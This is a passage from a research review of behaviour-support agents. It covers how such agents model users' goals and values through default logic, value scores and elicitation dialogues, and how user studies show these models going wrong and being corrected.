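An agent's advice also depends on how firmly the user means what he says. In the first version, the agent plans a day for someone who wants to exercise once a day, and all three schedules it finds include jogging. If he asks whether he could avoid jogging, the agent keeps these schedules and adds a fourth, with the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon. If he says he is too ill to exercise, the agent removes all exercise.

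The first version stores the user's goal of exercising as a fact, which contradicts a day without exercise. Wolff and colleagues warn that correcting this contradiction may delete information about the user's goals. The agent might then stop mentioning exercise, even after the user recovers from the flu. In the second version, the agent selects goals with default rules, so it can drop the goal for a day and keep the rule behind it. The user would still have to tell the agent that he was well again, because the updates are permanent. Wolff and colleagues leave temporary exceptions to future work.

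Another of their corrections adds rest as a goal, which is achieved when the user does none of the four exercises. Wolff and colleagues rank this goal above the others and, for the time being, let it apply in all circumstances. The logic works correctly, and the agent recommends rest. But it would also recommend rest every day after that, whatever the user's blood pressure, so a man who wanted only an occasional day off could end up with an agent that never recommends exercise.

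Wolff and colleagues prove that after a correction, the agent can always find at least one consistent extension if its facts are consistent, but they can't guarantee that any of these extensions respects all the priorities. This problem can arise when a rule or preference is added, though not when one is deleted. For example, a new rule may create a loop in which a low-priority rule has to fire before the agent can apply a high-priority one. Wolff and colleagues admit that users may find this hard to understand. If several extensions remain after the agent has applied all its rankings, they assume that it has some way to choose between them.

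Wolff and colleagues had not built either version when they published them. They planned to build the exercise agent and to study whether people can understand how it is organised.

### Finding the faulty step

The 2024 papers assume that the agent and the user already know why the advice was wrong. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a dialogue for finding the cause of a misalignment, which is when the support doesn't fit what the user wants. The agent explains its reasoning so that the user can look for mistakes in it. Wolff and colleagues stress that the aim isn't to persuade the user or win their trust.

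The agent first presents its goal, the recommended action and the relevant circumstances. For instance, it may recommend a run because the user wants a high-intensity workout and it isn't raining. The user picks the item he disagrees with. If the agent treats that item as certain, it shows him a minimal set of stored facts that led to it, and he deletes whatever is wrong. If the item is only an assumption, the agent asks what he would like instead. He can name an alternative or answer "anything except this".

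The next step depends on why the agent didn't choose his alternative:

- If it had found the alternative possible but ranked it lower, it shows him which preference was responsible, and he can change it.
- If it has no rule for the alternative, it asks when it should consider it and how to rank it.
- If other information rules out the alternative, it shows him that information, and he again picks the item that is wrong.
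- If a condition for the alternative isn't met, it tells him which one. He can confirm that the condition does hold, or ask whether the agent could have assumed it.

In the example of the run, the user's agent can also recommend a rowing machine, which he likes less. Its rule for running requires dry weather, while its rule for rowing has no conditions. It has started to rain, but the agent still has dry weather stored as a fact. If the user picks "it isn't raining" as the mistake, the agent shows him this fact and he deletes it. The agent can no longer apply its rule for running, so it recommends the rowing machine. When it next learns that the weather is dry, it will recommend a run again.

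He might just as easily pick the run, since that is what he objects to. The agent then asks what he would rather do, and he chooses the rowing machine. The agent shows him that he has ranked running above rowing. If he reverses the ranking, he gets the right advice today but the wrong advice on every dry day afterwards. The agent has explained each step correctly, but he has corrected the wrong one. Asking him whether he would also prefer rowing in dry weather would probably reveal the mistake. The dialogue doesn't include such a check or let him ask what-if questions.

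Wolff and colleagues had not tested the dialogue with users. They wanted to find out whether people feel the fixed answers cover everything they want to say. They also doubted that users should be able to change everything, because some changes could make the agent useless or unsafe. The rule about blood pressure might need protection, since it may come from a doctor. If so, the agent would have to explain why it won't accept a correction, which would again raise the question of who has authority over it.

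### Can values share a scale?

Tielman's method assumes that values are commensurable, meaning that people can measure them on a common scale. A score of 2 for health must be worth as much as a score of 2 for sustainability, or the total makes no sense. The 2019 paper also assumes ratio measurement, so a score of 4 must mean twice as much as a score of 2. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is trivial.

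The assumption affects the advice. In the cycling example, suppose the man had tripled his numbers for health, so that cycling scored 6 instead of 2 and snow subtracted 9 instead of 3. Cycling would still be good for his health on a dry day and bad for it in the snow, in the same proportions. But on a snowy day when he is late, cycling's total score would fall from 3 to 1, and the agent would recommend the tram. That change is reasonable if he chose the larger numbers with sustainability and punctuality in mind, because they would then mean that health matters more to him. If he was thinking only about health, the agent can't infer from his answer how to trade it for punctuality.

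Some philosophers go further and argue that certain values can't be compared precisely at all, because a small improvement to one option doesn't always settle the choice. Suppose the man is torn between a route that is better for his health and one that is better for the environment, and the road on one of them is then made slightly smoother. He may well still be torn, which he wouldn't be if the two routes had been exactly equal. Tielman's method can only treat him as indifferent between the routes, and as soon as one of them gains a tenth of a point, the agent requires it and forbids the other.

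The best practical defence of comparing values is that people make such choices every morning, and an agent that did not compare values could rarely help. Tielman and colleagues say that the comparison lets an agent compute advice, and hope that further research will find a way to do without a common scale. An agent could already do without one for some choices. If one route is better for health and no worse for any other value, the agent can recommend it without weighing health against anything else. For the remaining choices, it could still use the common scale, or show the user what he would gain and lose and let him decide.

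Kließ's probabilities avoid the problem because they describe how often someone keeps to a norm, but they would not help a man choose between two resolutions when he has time for only one. Kola and colleagues predict the priority of social situations, which would again rank very different things, such as a sister's troubles and a meeting with the boss, in a single order.

Wolff's framework comes closest to an answer. It ranks options instead of scoring them and doesn't require a complete ranking, so a user can leave running and yoga unranked if he can't compare them. A small improvement to one of them wouldn't force a decision. However, leaving them unranked gives the agent two equally acceptable extensions and no method within the framework for choosing between them. The obvious solution would be to offer the user both.

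The framework also avoids comparing values by leaving them out of the user model, though Wolff and colleagues mention them as a possible later addition. Their agent stores that a user prefers running to weight training, but not whether he runs for his health, for the fresh air or to see a friend who runs with him. When he can't run, it recommends weights whatever his reason, although a walk with the friend might suit him much better if he runs to see that friend.

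## How a model of a user's values comes out wrong (2021–2024)

An agent that derives its advice from values, as Tielman and colleagues proposed, must be told what those values are. Berka and colleagues tested whether visually impaired travellers could tell a program their values in conversation. They could, but they and the program misunderstood each other in many ways, and some of the mistakes ended up in the user model. The result is value misrepresentation, a difference between the values in the model and the values the user holds. An assistant with such a model might send a traveller by the quicker route when he would prefer the safer one.

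### Seven conversations in Czech

In the first study, seven people aged 32 to 69 each talked to the program in Czech for up to 45 minutes. Speech recognition for Czech was unreliable, so an experimenter in the room typed in every answer word for word. The program first asked for a travel activity in which help would be useful. It then built a tree by asking for more specific ways of doing that activity, called "concretizations", and for their parts. When it asked about values, participants could name anything they liked.

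In one published exchange, the program asks, "Which values does the activity searching for a tram stop promote or demote?" The user says, "Independence." The program asks whether searching for the stop influences independence, and then whether the influence is positive or negative. The user says, "Positively." The program asks, "Is the value independence influenced positively?" When the user agrees, it reads out the result and asks him to confirm it once more.

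The user has to give five answers to store one value for one small part of a journey. Berka and colleagues suspect that this checking, which participants found slow and annoying, was the main cause of the program's poor usability. The checking ensures that the program has recorded the right word, but the user may still mean something different from what the program has stored. For example, he may mean that finding the tram stop by himself makes him feel independent, or that only an independent person would go looking for it alone. In the second case, the value influences the activity and not the other way round.

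Participants reversed the relation in this way more than once. One named the presence of a friend as a value that swimming promotes, but probably meant that swimming is better with a friend. The Czech wording of the question may have contributed to this.

Answers such as "fear" caused a different problem. A traveller who says that a tram crossing influences fear positively most likely means that it makes him more afraid. If the program asked him to confirm this, he would truthfully say yes, and the model would list the crossing as good for one of his values. A method like Tielman's would then give the crossing a higher score because it frightens him.

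People also lost track of where they were in the tree. They often began with a very specific activity, and when the program asked for a more specific one, they tended to answer even though the question made little sense. Many activities in the finished trees had only one activity below them, which adds nothing because there is no choice to record. Berka and colleagues think participants may have felt obliged to answer or not realised that a branch could end.

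### How one misunderstanding leads to another

Three researchers sorted the experimenters' notes from this study and a second one into four levels of misalignment, the paper's term for misunderstandings in conversation. They found that confusion at one level could cause confusion at another.

| Misunderstanding | Example | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't understand how the model and the conversation are organised | Losing track of how activities and values are connected | One participant could not tell concretizations from parts |
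| The user doesn't understand a concept | Not knowing what the program means by "assistance" | One participant gave an answer the program could not process |
| The user doesn't know how to answer | Giving several answers at once when the program accepts only one | The program failed to recognise what the user had said |
| The program misunderstands the user | Hearing "on food" instead of "on foot" | The model contained a false entry if the user confirmed it |

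The program's own errors became a separate level of misunderstanding only in the second study, where speech recognition replaced the experimenter. To catch these errors, the program repeated what it had understood. When one participant began an answer with "Well maybe", the program took the phrase to be the name of an activity, and the participant rejected it. But the program also turned "on foot" into "on food" and "by foot" into "buy food". Two participants confirmed mistakes of this kind, and the false entries went into their models.

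Berka and colleagues explain that users either didn't notice the error or didn't want to bother correcting it. Both explanations are plausible. "On foot" and "on food" sound similar, and these users had no screen to show the difference. Many people would also say yes after a dozen confirmations just to get to the next question. The paper describes false entries in several cases but gives no rate, so it is unclear how much of a typical model was wrong.

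The evidence that confusion on one level causes confusion on the next is suggestive at best. It comes from a few people's remarks, and a participant who was tired or disliked the exercise might have been confused on several levels without one confusion causing another. Still, it led Berka and colleagues to think that users would have less trouble answering if they understood the tree and its concepts, so they sensibly simplified those first.

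### A simpler conversation

In the second study, eight visually impaired people talked to a revised program that asked for routes instead of "concretizations". The tree had a fixed shape, with a destination at the top, routes below it and the parts of each route below that. The program supplied the two destinations, a doctor and a favourite restaurant. It asked about values only for whole routes, and participants chose from the list of seven, which included comfort and wealth, or said that none applied. They also rated each value's importance to them from 1 to 10. A tutorial introduced the procedure.

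This time people were less confused about the tree's structure and about ways and parts. A few still gave the restaurant's location when the program asked for a route to it, but they made fewer such mistakes as the conversation went on. Their trees contained about as many activities as those in the first study, so the simpler structure doesn't seem to have made them say less. Some still found values difficult, though the list helped.

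Participants rated both versions on the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average rose from 38.2 to 59.7, which on a common interpretation of the scale is an improvement from unacceptable to barely acceptable. The difference is statistically significant but, with so few participants, very uncertain. The published figures are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 2 to 41 points.

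Even if the improvement is real, the two studies can't show which change produced it. The second study differed from the first in its participants, language, method of speech input, wording, tree, list and tutorial. Berka and colleagues point out that the score rose although speech recognition had replaced a person who made no mistakes. The participants were all native Czech speakers who had to use English. These handicaps make it more plausible that the redesign helped. But the score measures how usable people found the program, and a program they found usable could still have stored the wrong values.

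With the simpler model, the program is also less able to explain its advice. Because it collects information about values only for whole routes, it records that the traveller considers one route safer but not which part makes the difference. If roadworks close that route, the program has little basis for choosing another. Berka and colleagues acknowledge this tension between what a model can represent and what users can understand.

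### Which errors better speech recognition would prevent

The technology of the time caused some of these problems. Besides the trouble with "on foot", the speech software turned "health" into "house" three times in a row. This frustrated the user but did not harm the model, because "house" was not on the list of values. The program also failed to recognise activities unlike its stored examples, such as looking for a free seat in the restaurant. Newer software would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, and it could accept "all of them" as an answer.

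Better speech recognition could not have prevented the confusion about values. In the first study, a person typed in every word correctly, and participants still named things they wanted to avoid or reversed the relation between a value and an activity. Berka and colleagues expect confusion about concepts and structure to persist in any conversation about such a model, but they say studies with other kinds of agent are needed to establish this.

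A program that handles language better might flag "fear" as an odd answer and prompt the traveller to explain it. Or it might store "safety" instead without telling him. That would often be right, but when it was wrong, he wouldn't know to correct it. The researchers faced the same choice when they compiled their list. They counted "company of a friend" as socializing and "personal freedom" as independence. They left out access to information, which some participants had asked for, reasoning that people want information in order to arrive sooner or more safely.

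### Free answers and listed values

A list shows people what kind of answer the program expects, and it can prevent a misheard word from being recorded as a value. But someone who doesn't understand what it means to promote a value can still pick "safety", and the answer will look as good as anyone else's. The second study may have found less confusion about values partly because the list hid it. Some participants also had trouble remembering all seven items when the program read the list aloud.

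In *Linking actions to value categories*, Moonen and Tielman (2020) looked for a way to shorten such lists without leaving out what people want to say. They asked seven Delft researchers who knew the literature on values to rank, for each of 40 everyday actions, the three of Schwartz's ten basic values most likely to motivate it. Moonen and Tielman gave 4 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and kept every value with at least 9 points.

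Moonen and Tielman then asked people online which value would most likely underlie each of 19 actions. One group chose from Schwartz's full list of values and the other from the shorter lists. After removing people who had failed a control question or clicked through too quickly, they had 135 participants. Those with the shorter lists answered faster and found the task easier. Both groups said they had found the answer they wanted for most of the questions, with averages of 2.95 for the full list and 3.01 for the shorter ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

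This is fair evidence that short lists save effort but weak evidence that they leave out nothing important, because people can't easily miss an option they haven't seen. Moonen and Tielman acknowledge that their participants may not have thought of anything else, and that no participant saw both lists. Both groups also had to choose from a list, so the experiment doesn't compare listed values with free answers.

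When the seven researchers scored values for travel themselves, they favoured stimulation, hedonism and self-direction, presumably because they were thinking of holidays. None of them put security among the top three. A short list based on these scores would offer a blind traveller nothing under security, the basic value that covers safety, although safety was one of the seven values that Berka and colleagues listed for travellers like him.

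A reasonable compromise would be to show a short list and let people add their own values, which most respondents in Pommeranz's online survey wanted to do. The program would then need information about what each new value meant and which activities affected it, and the Czech participants had trouble with this step.

### How the form of a question can distort the answer

In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft compared other ways of asking, each testing one version of the program on about 15 people. Participants considered four situations in which a healthy plan competes with something else, such as drinking water at a party where most people drink soda. The programs used text, graphics or speech. Some asked about each option separately, and others had people compare two. Participants then reviewed the resulting model and corrected it.

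The results are too contradictory to recommend any version. With text, people corrected an average of 5.1 links between actions and values after separate questions and 0.8 after comparisons. But with graphics, they corrected 1.3 after separate questions and 5.3 after comparisons. With speech and separate questions, they corrected 3.6.

Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, suspects that differences in procedure are to blame. Participants who compared options in text corrected their models alone, and people working alone seemed satisfied sooner. He also doubts that a corrected model is a reliable standard, because people may look for mistakes that aren't there when a researcher invites them to correct some. Four people tried all five versions, but they were the student researchers themselves (Kastelein, 2023, *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values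 Elicited through a Textual Interface*).

The projects are more useful as a source of examples. In Krupskis's version, a user who found water much more enjoyable than soda would get a score of +10 for water and −10 for soda, so someone who loves both but prefers water would appear to hate soda. Kastelein noticed that some people chose "neutral" when they didn't understand a question, and the model then recorded that the action had no effect on their values. *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation* (Voorneveld, 2023) reports that more than half of the people interviewed said the situations could mean many things, so they had to make their own assumptions, which the models did not record.

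In *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, Mendez (2023) reports that some participants answered with their long-term values in mind, so their answers didn't match what they actually do. An agent meant to help people change may need to know those long-term values. But Mendez often sat beside the participants as they answered, and she warns that they may have said what they thought was expected rather than what they valued.

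### The argument against learning values from behaviour

Berka and colleagues reject the idea of avoiding these difficulties by having a program watch what people do instead of questioning them. They argue that values "cannot be learned from current behavior", because people whose behaviour already matched their values perfectly would not need support to change it.

On this argument, behaviour is an imperfect guide to values, but it can still be useful. If a man sets his alarm for an early run three times a week but gets up for only one, a program that recorded only his runs would underestimate how much he cares about exercise. One that also recorded the alarms might estimate it rather well.

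People may also need support for reasons other than a gap between their values and their behaviour. A blind man who always crosses at traffic lights may be doing what he thinks best and still need help finding the lights in an unfamiliar street. His past crossings are good evidence that he values safety. The argument works better for someone who wants to change a habit than for many of the travellers in the study.

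*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger objection to relying only on behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong had argued that it is not feasible to infer both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it from behaviour alone. Suppose the man turns off his alarm every morning. He may prefer sleep to running, or prefer running and be bad at getting up. Both explanations fit the record, and another month of records wouldn't show which is right. The program needs a further assumption or another source of information.

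The obvious way to learn a user's values is to ask him, but as Pommeranz pointed out, his answer may partly depend on the question. It therefore seems unwise to rely entirely on either behaviour or answers. Berka and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, suggesting that behavioural data could provide a first version of a model for the user to build on.

### What citizens chose and the reasons they gave

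Liscio and colleagues, who include Jonker, combined the two sources. They studied citizens' opinions on public policy, not support agents. In the spring of 2020, 1,376 people answered an online survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting residents organise their own energy supply or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. They could also explain their choices in writing, and 876 did, giving 3,229 reasons. Four annotators had labelled the values in these texts, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

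To estimate a person's values from the points alone, they first linked each policy to the values that at least 20 of the written reasons mentioned in connection with it. They then scored each value by adding up the points the person had given to the policies linked to it. This worked badly because cost-effectiveness was linked to all six policies, so it scored 100 and came first or joint first for everybody, whatever they had chosen.

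Liscio and colleagues therefore gave priority to the written reasons. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of it.

In an invented example, a resident gives 70 points to the policy in which the municipality takes the lead and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge. That reason counts as leadership.

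| Value | Score from her points | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |

She mentioned leadership although two other values scored higher, so the method assumes that those two had nothing to do with her support for the first policy and subtracts the 70 points they got from it. It then breaks the tie between the remaining three in favour of leadership, because she mentioned it.

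Putting leadership first seems right, but the rest of the ranking is odd. Self-determination, which in this survey means residents making their own decisions about renewable energy, now ranks above cost-effectiveness, even though she didn't mention self-determination and wants the municipality to take charge. This happens because the method lowers only the values that ranked above the one she named. It also takes her silence about a value as evidence that it matters less to her, although people often don't mention what they take for granted, such as that a policy shouldn't waste money.

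Two people who knew the survey read some of the participants' choices and written reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Both judged 269 of the comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 (45 per cent). Where they agreed, the method that combined participants' points with their written reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used points alone. Using the written reasons alone worked almost as well as the combined method.

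The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use the reasons, because the two judges had read the same explanations. The participants never got to say whether a ranking was right. If two people disagree about a person's values more often than they agree, even after reading that person's explanation, a program's estimate deserves little confidence until the person has seen it.

### Asking when choices and reasons conflict

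Liscio and colleagues wanted an agent to approach people whose choices and reasons pointed to different values. The agent may have misread the person's reasons, in which case the person can correct it. The person may also really be inconsistent, and might then reconsider a choice or give a further reason. To save effort, the agent would begin with the people whose choices and reasons gave the most different rankings of values.

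The survey was already over, so Liscio and colleagues simulated the participants' answers with the annotators' labels. A language model learned from these labels to recognise values in the remaining explanations, and the researchers compared ways of choosing whom to "ask" next. Choosing the people with the largest conflicts was not significantly better than choosing at random. The first method tended to pick people who had written very little, because a short explanation produces a ranking full of ties, which differs greatly from the ranking based on points. These people gave the language model few explanations to learn from.

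The simulation measured how much the corrections improved the estimates for everyone else, so it provides little evidence about whether asking would help the person who is asked. It also covered only misread explanations. No participant had the chance to reconsider an inconsistent choice, and prompting people to do so may be the most interesting effect of asking.

The survey also does not settle the disagreement about behaviour. Dividing 100 points among policies takes no willpower, so the participants, unlike people who turn off the alarm, had little reason to choose against their values. If anything, the results support asking people, because the participants' written explanations were much more informative than their choices.

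But an agent can still use behaviour to decide what to ask about. Suppose a blind traveller has said that safety comes first, and then takes the crossing without traffic lights every morning. An agent that relied only on what he said would keep recommending the route with lights. It would conclude that he cares more about speed if it relied only on his behaviour. If it asked him, he might explain that the lights on the other route no longer make a sound, which makes that route less safe for him.

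## Conversations that correct the agent's picture of the user (2022–2026)

The traveller can tell his assistant that the lights have gone silent only if it asks him and he is willing to answer. Pei-Yu Chen and her Delft and Twente colleagues use the term "alignment dialogue" for a conversation in which user and agent find out why the support did not fit and correct the user model. Berka's program questioned people before giving them any advice, whereas an alignment dialogue takes place while someone is using the agent, often just after they have ignored its advice. This makes the conversation more delicate, because asking why someone skipped a run may bring out something useful but can also sound like a telling-off.

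### Support, user model and behaviour

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alignment:

- between the agent's support and what the user needs or wants
- between the agent's user model and the user's own picture of himself
- between what the user does and what he would like to do

Suppose John's agent reminds him to go running on Tuesday evening, but he stays at home. If he still wants to run but can't bring himself to go, his behaviour doesn't match his wishes. If he has lost interest in running and the agent doesn't know, its user model doesn't match his picture of himself. The reminder may be the wrong support in both cases, but for different reasons.

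The agent can observe only that John did not run. Since it can't inspect his picture of himself, Chen and colleagues treat the missed run as a sign that something may be wrong. They concentrate on whether the support fits his needs, which they consider the broadest kind of alignment, encompassing the other two. That claim goes a little too far, because in their scenario of the man who cycles for the sake of the environment, the user model is wrong and the support still fits. A man who wanted a reminder, got it and still didn't run may also have had the support he asked for. The agent therefore can't conclude from a missed run that it made a mistake, or from a completed run that its picture of the user is correct.

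Support may not fit the user because the agent reasoned badly, because its user model was wrong from the start, or because something has changed. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes in the user's circumstances (such as the weather or a birthday), internal state (such as stress or illness) and desired behaviour. An agent that confuses them will make the wrong correction.

### How the dialogue is organised

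Chen and colleagues describe a dialogue that either the user or the agent can start. The agent might start it at a regular check-in, or when the user does something unexpected. They begin with a "support conversation" about the immediate problem, in which they may reschedule or cancel the activity, or the agent may try to persuade the user to do it after all. The dialogue can end there, but if the agent needs more information, it moves on to a "user model conversation" about the user's reasons and values, and updates the model if necessary. The two conversations can overlap, because a permanent change to a schedule also changes the user model.

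In their main example, John tells the agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise. He says he is still motivated but wants more variety. The agent asks what he would like to include, and he requests swimming and more random suggestions. The agent agrees and asks whether he needs anything else.

After three questions the agent can improve the schedule, but it hasn't learned why John wants variety. If he is bored, he may welcome any new sport. If running has started to hurt his knees, the agent should probably suggest less running, not just add swimming. The user model conversation is supposed to bring out such reasons.

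The conversation is easy for John here because he raises the subject himself. Such a conversation is harder when the agent starts it by pointing out a missed session. Even in the example, the question about his motivation could sound like a reproach.

Chen and colleagues also argue that open conversation may reduce the risk of manipulation. They cite Sax, who warns that the providers of health apps could use the techniques that personalise support to steer users towards the providers' own ends. When an agent asks direct questions, users can see what it is asking and decide how much to tell it. But a user who tells an app what matters most to him also gives its provider a good idea of how to influence him, and the conversation doesn't show him how the provider uses his answers.

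### What 13 people thought of the agent's questions

To find out how people would react, Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups of about an hour and a half each, with 13 adults in total, whose average age was 26. The participants read six scenarios about John and imagined themselves in his place. In four, he departs from his plan because of bad weather, his mood, a birthday party or a change in the activities he wants to do. The fifth is the cycling scenario, and in the sixth the agent keeps asking him to exercise after he has refused several times.

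Each scenario came with one or two written dialogues. In some versions, the agent accepted John's immediate reason, while in others it tried to find the value behind that reason. For example, if John didn't want to run because it was raining, the agent might learn by asking more questions that he valued comfort.

Most participants disliked these deeper questions, even when they understood their purpose. They found mentions of values sarcastic or passive-aggressive, including when the agent was only acknowledging that a value was important to John. They also found it odd when the agent asked whether a lapse was a one-off. But an agent needs that information to decide whether to make an exception or change a rule, as the runner's corrections in Wolff's default-logic framework show.

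Chen and colleagues quote several participants' remarks about the agent's wording. One participant felt judged by a sentence that began "Since you're going to have unhealthy food", and another objected to the term "cheat meal". An offer to balance the party food with a "bland diet" sounded like a punishment. A question about whether health mattered more than comfort made one person feel guilty, and a reminder that John had set the goal himself was annoying. Another participant couldn't see why the agent asked whether convenience was important.

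The researchers suggest several reasons why participants disliked questions about values. Values are abstract, and people aren't used to discussing them with a program. The conversation may also have become personal too quickly or come at a bad time. Or participants may have thought the agent was demanding a justification, especially since a conversation can make it seem like a person with opinions about their behaviour. The focus groups can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters to designers. A short introduction might help people who are confused by the question but would do little for people who don't want to justify themselves to a program.

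The participants did not want the agent to give in at once, either. They preferred it to make a suggestion, such as moving the session to another day. Beyond that, they disagreed. One wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on a tiring day, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. A third thought John should be able to tell the app that he wasn't working out that day, after which the app should leave him alone.

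Chen and colleagues drew advice for designers from these comments. The agent should respond to lapses with empathy, offer alternative ways to reach the goal and give factual explanations for its advice. Designers should choose wording carefully and let users control when a dialogue begins and ends. They should also adapt the agent's manner to the user, since one participant pointed out that people might want either a tough trainer or a very empathetic one.

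This advice is sensible, but most of it would apply to any coach. It helps more with the support conversation than with the questions about values, which caused much of the trouble. The researchers mainly suggest that the agent explain why it is asking those questions. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral thesis that brings this research together, adds that the agent could name some reasons why people might resist the advice, and accept them without judgement, before asking for the user's own. That could make it easier for users to admit to something embarrassing, but it could also lead them to agree with a reason that isn't quite theirs, as a list of values can.

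The participants were few and close in age, and the researchers recruited some of them through their own networks. The participants also only read the conversations and did not take part in them. Feeling guilty on John's behalf may differ from feeling guilty about one's own missed run. People might mind the agent's questions more when the lapse is their own, or they might be glad of the chance to explain it.

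### Three ways to ask for a reason

In a larger study, *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) had 234 people discuss their own health goals with an agent. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research; 83 per cent were under 35 and about 69 per cent had a university degree. Each participant named a health goal and three situations that might make it difficult to keep to. The agent then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random, using one of three strategies.

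One strategy was inspired by the laddering interview, which researchers use to find the values behind people's choices. Like the counsellors Pommeranz consulted, the interviewer starts with something concrete and keeps asking why it matters. Suppose a woman avoids the gym after work because it is crowded. She dislikes the crowd because she feels watched, and she dislikes feeling watched because it damages her self-respect. Her answers form a chain from an attribute of the situation (the crowd) to a consequence (feeling watched) to a value (self-respect).

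The agent's version of laddering had four fixed questions: what factors in the situation influenced the participant's choice, why this was important, what feeling it gave them, and why they felt that way. Chen and colleagues describe this as a series of why-questions, although only two ask why. The agent also could not adapt its next question to the last answer, whereas a human interviewer would, so the experiment is a weak test of laddering itself.

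The second strategy used focused open questions. The agent said it would discuss three aspects of the situation: the social aspects, the context and the participant's personal values. It explained each one and asked how that aspect contributed to the participant's choice. In the multiple-choice strategy, the agent asked the same three questions but offered lists of answers, which included how often the participant was in touch with the others involved, the weather, and values such as self-respect and fun.

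At the end, the agent inserted the answers into a summary template, and participants rated how accurately and completely the summary gave their reasons. They also rated the conversation and their self-conscious emotions, which people feel when they judge themselves. The questionnaire covered shame, guilt, authentic pride (which comes from a sense of accomplishment) and hubristic pride (which is closer to arrogance). The table gives the average ratings.

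| Measure | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy of the summary (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Hubristic pride (1–5) | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.60 |

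### Shame, guilt and pride

After the focus groups, Chen and colleagues expected why-questions to produce stronger self-conscious emotions. Average shame and guilt were higher with why-questions, but the differences were not statistically significant. With fewer than about 80 people per strategy and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The results make it unlikely that why-questions cause much more shame than the other strategies, but they don't rule out a small increase.

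A participant's general tendency to feel ashamed was a better predictor of shame and guilt after the conversation. Before the conversation, participants had rated how they would react to imaginary situations, which gave each of them a score for shame proneness. People who scored one point higher reported on average 0.43 points more shame and 0.46 points more guilt afterwards. These figures come from the article's regression table, but its text swaps them. Some people may therefore feel bad about a lapse however the agent phrases its questions.

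The why-questions did lower authentic pride, by 0.28 points compared with focused questions, after allowing for how motivated participants were to reach their goals. Chen and colleagues suggest that the why-questions seemed to challenge those goals or demand a justification. This would fit the complaints in the focus groups.

But the strategies also differed in other ways. The focused dialogue began with a statement of what it would cover, had one fewer question, and didn't ask about feelings. Someone who has just described how bad it feels to skip the gym may report less pride for that reason alone. To find out whether the word "why" does any harm, the researchers would have to change only the wording.

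They also measured these emotions only after the conversation and had no group that went without one. Because they assigned the strategies at random, they could compare them with each other, but they couldn't tell whether talking to the agent, whatever strategy it used, made people feel guiltier than they already did. The participants were discussing situations they expected to face, so none of them had to explain a failure that the agent had just detected.

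### Experience and completeness

The effect on dialogue experience depended on education. Participants with a degree gave the why-questions an average rating of 4.02 on a seven-point scale and the focused questions 4.42, a statistically significant difference. Those whose highest qualification was from high school gave the why-questions 4.43 and the focused questions 4.25. Only 17 high-school participants answered the why-questions, too few to conclude that this group preferred them, but the results give no evidence that why-questions worsen the experience for everyone.

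Chen and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the extra time and thought that open questions require. This doesn't explain the result well, because the focused questions were open too, and people with less education should also find why-questions an effort. The researchers also think the focused questions may suit people with degrees better. One possible reason is that terms such as "contextual aspects" are more familiar to them.

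Multiple choice made the summary seem less complete, by 0.41 points compared with the focused questions, while the why-questions did nearly as well as the focused ones. Chen and colleagues blame the general open questions for the lower completeness in their conclusion, but they attribute it to multiple choice in their discussion, and their regression table shows the same. It isn't surprising that people find something missing when they can only pick from a list. For example, a parent who stays home because a child has a fever can't convey that by choosing "relationship with others".

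Choosing from a list can also produce answers that make no sense. One participant who wanted to go to the gym, when explaining why illness would prevent it, chose the frequency of contact with other people as a reason. The participant may have misunderstood the option or clicked at random. If the agent stored this answer, it might later look for a social cause of the illness.

The strategies did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all the ratings were high. The ratings are weak evidence that the agent understood anything, because it only put people's own answers into a template. It did not have to interpret them or change a user model, and it gave no new advice. The experiment therefore tested how to collect reasons, but not the later steps where a correction could go wrong.

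The results on pride and experience are also less certain than they may look. Chen and colleagues used a stepwise procedure, in which a program adds and removes predictors until it finds the best-fitting combination. This tends to exaggerate the effects that remain, and both results were only just significant at the usual level.

### How often values came up

Two of the strategies produced open-ended answers, which the researchers searched for new information about social aspects, context and values. A second person checked a third of the answers. When the agent directly asked which personal values had contributed to a choice, 51 per cent of the answers contained new information, and 30 per cent of those mentioned a value. So only about 15 per cent of all answers to this question revealed a new value.

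With the why-questions, values made up 23 per cent of the new information in answers to the second question and 29 per cent in answers to the fourth, but only 27 per cent of answers to the fourth contained anything new. New values came up in about 14 per cent of all answers to the second question, 8 per cent of those to the fourth and 2 or 3 per cent of those to each of the others.

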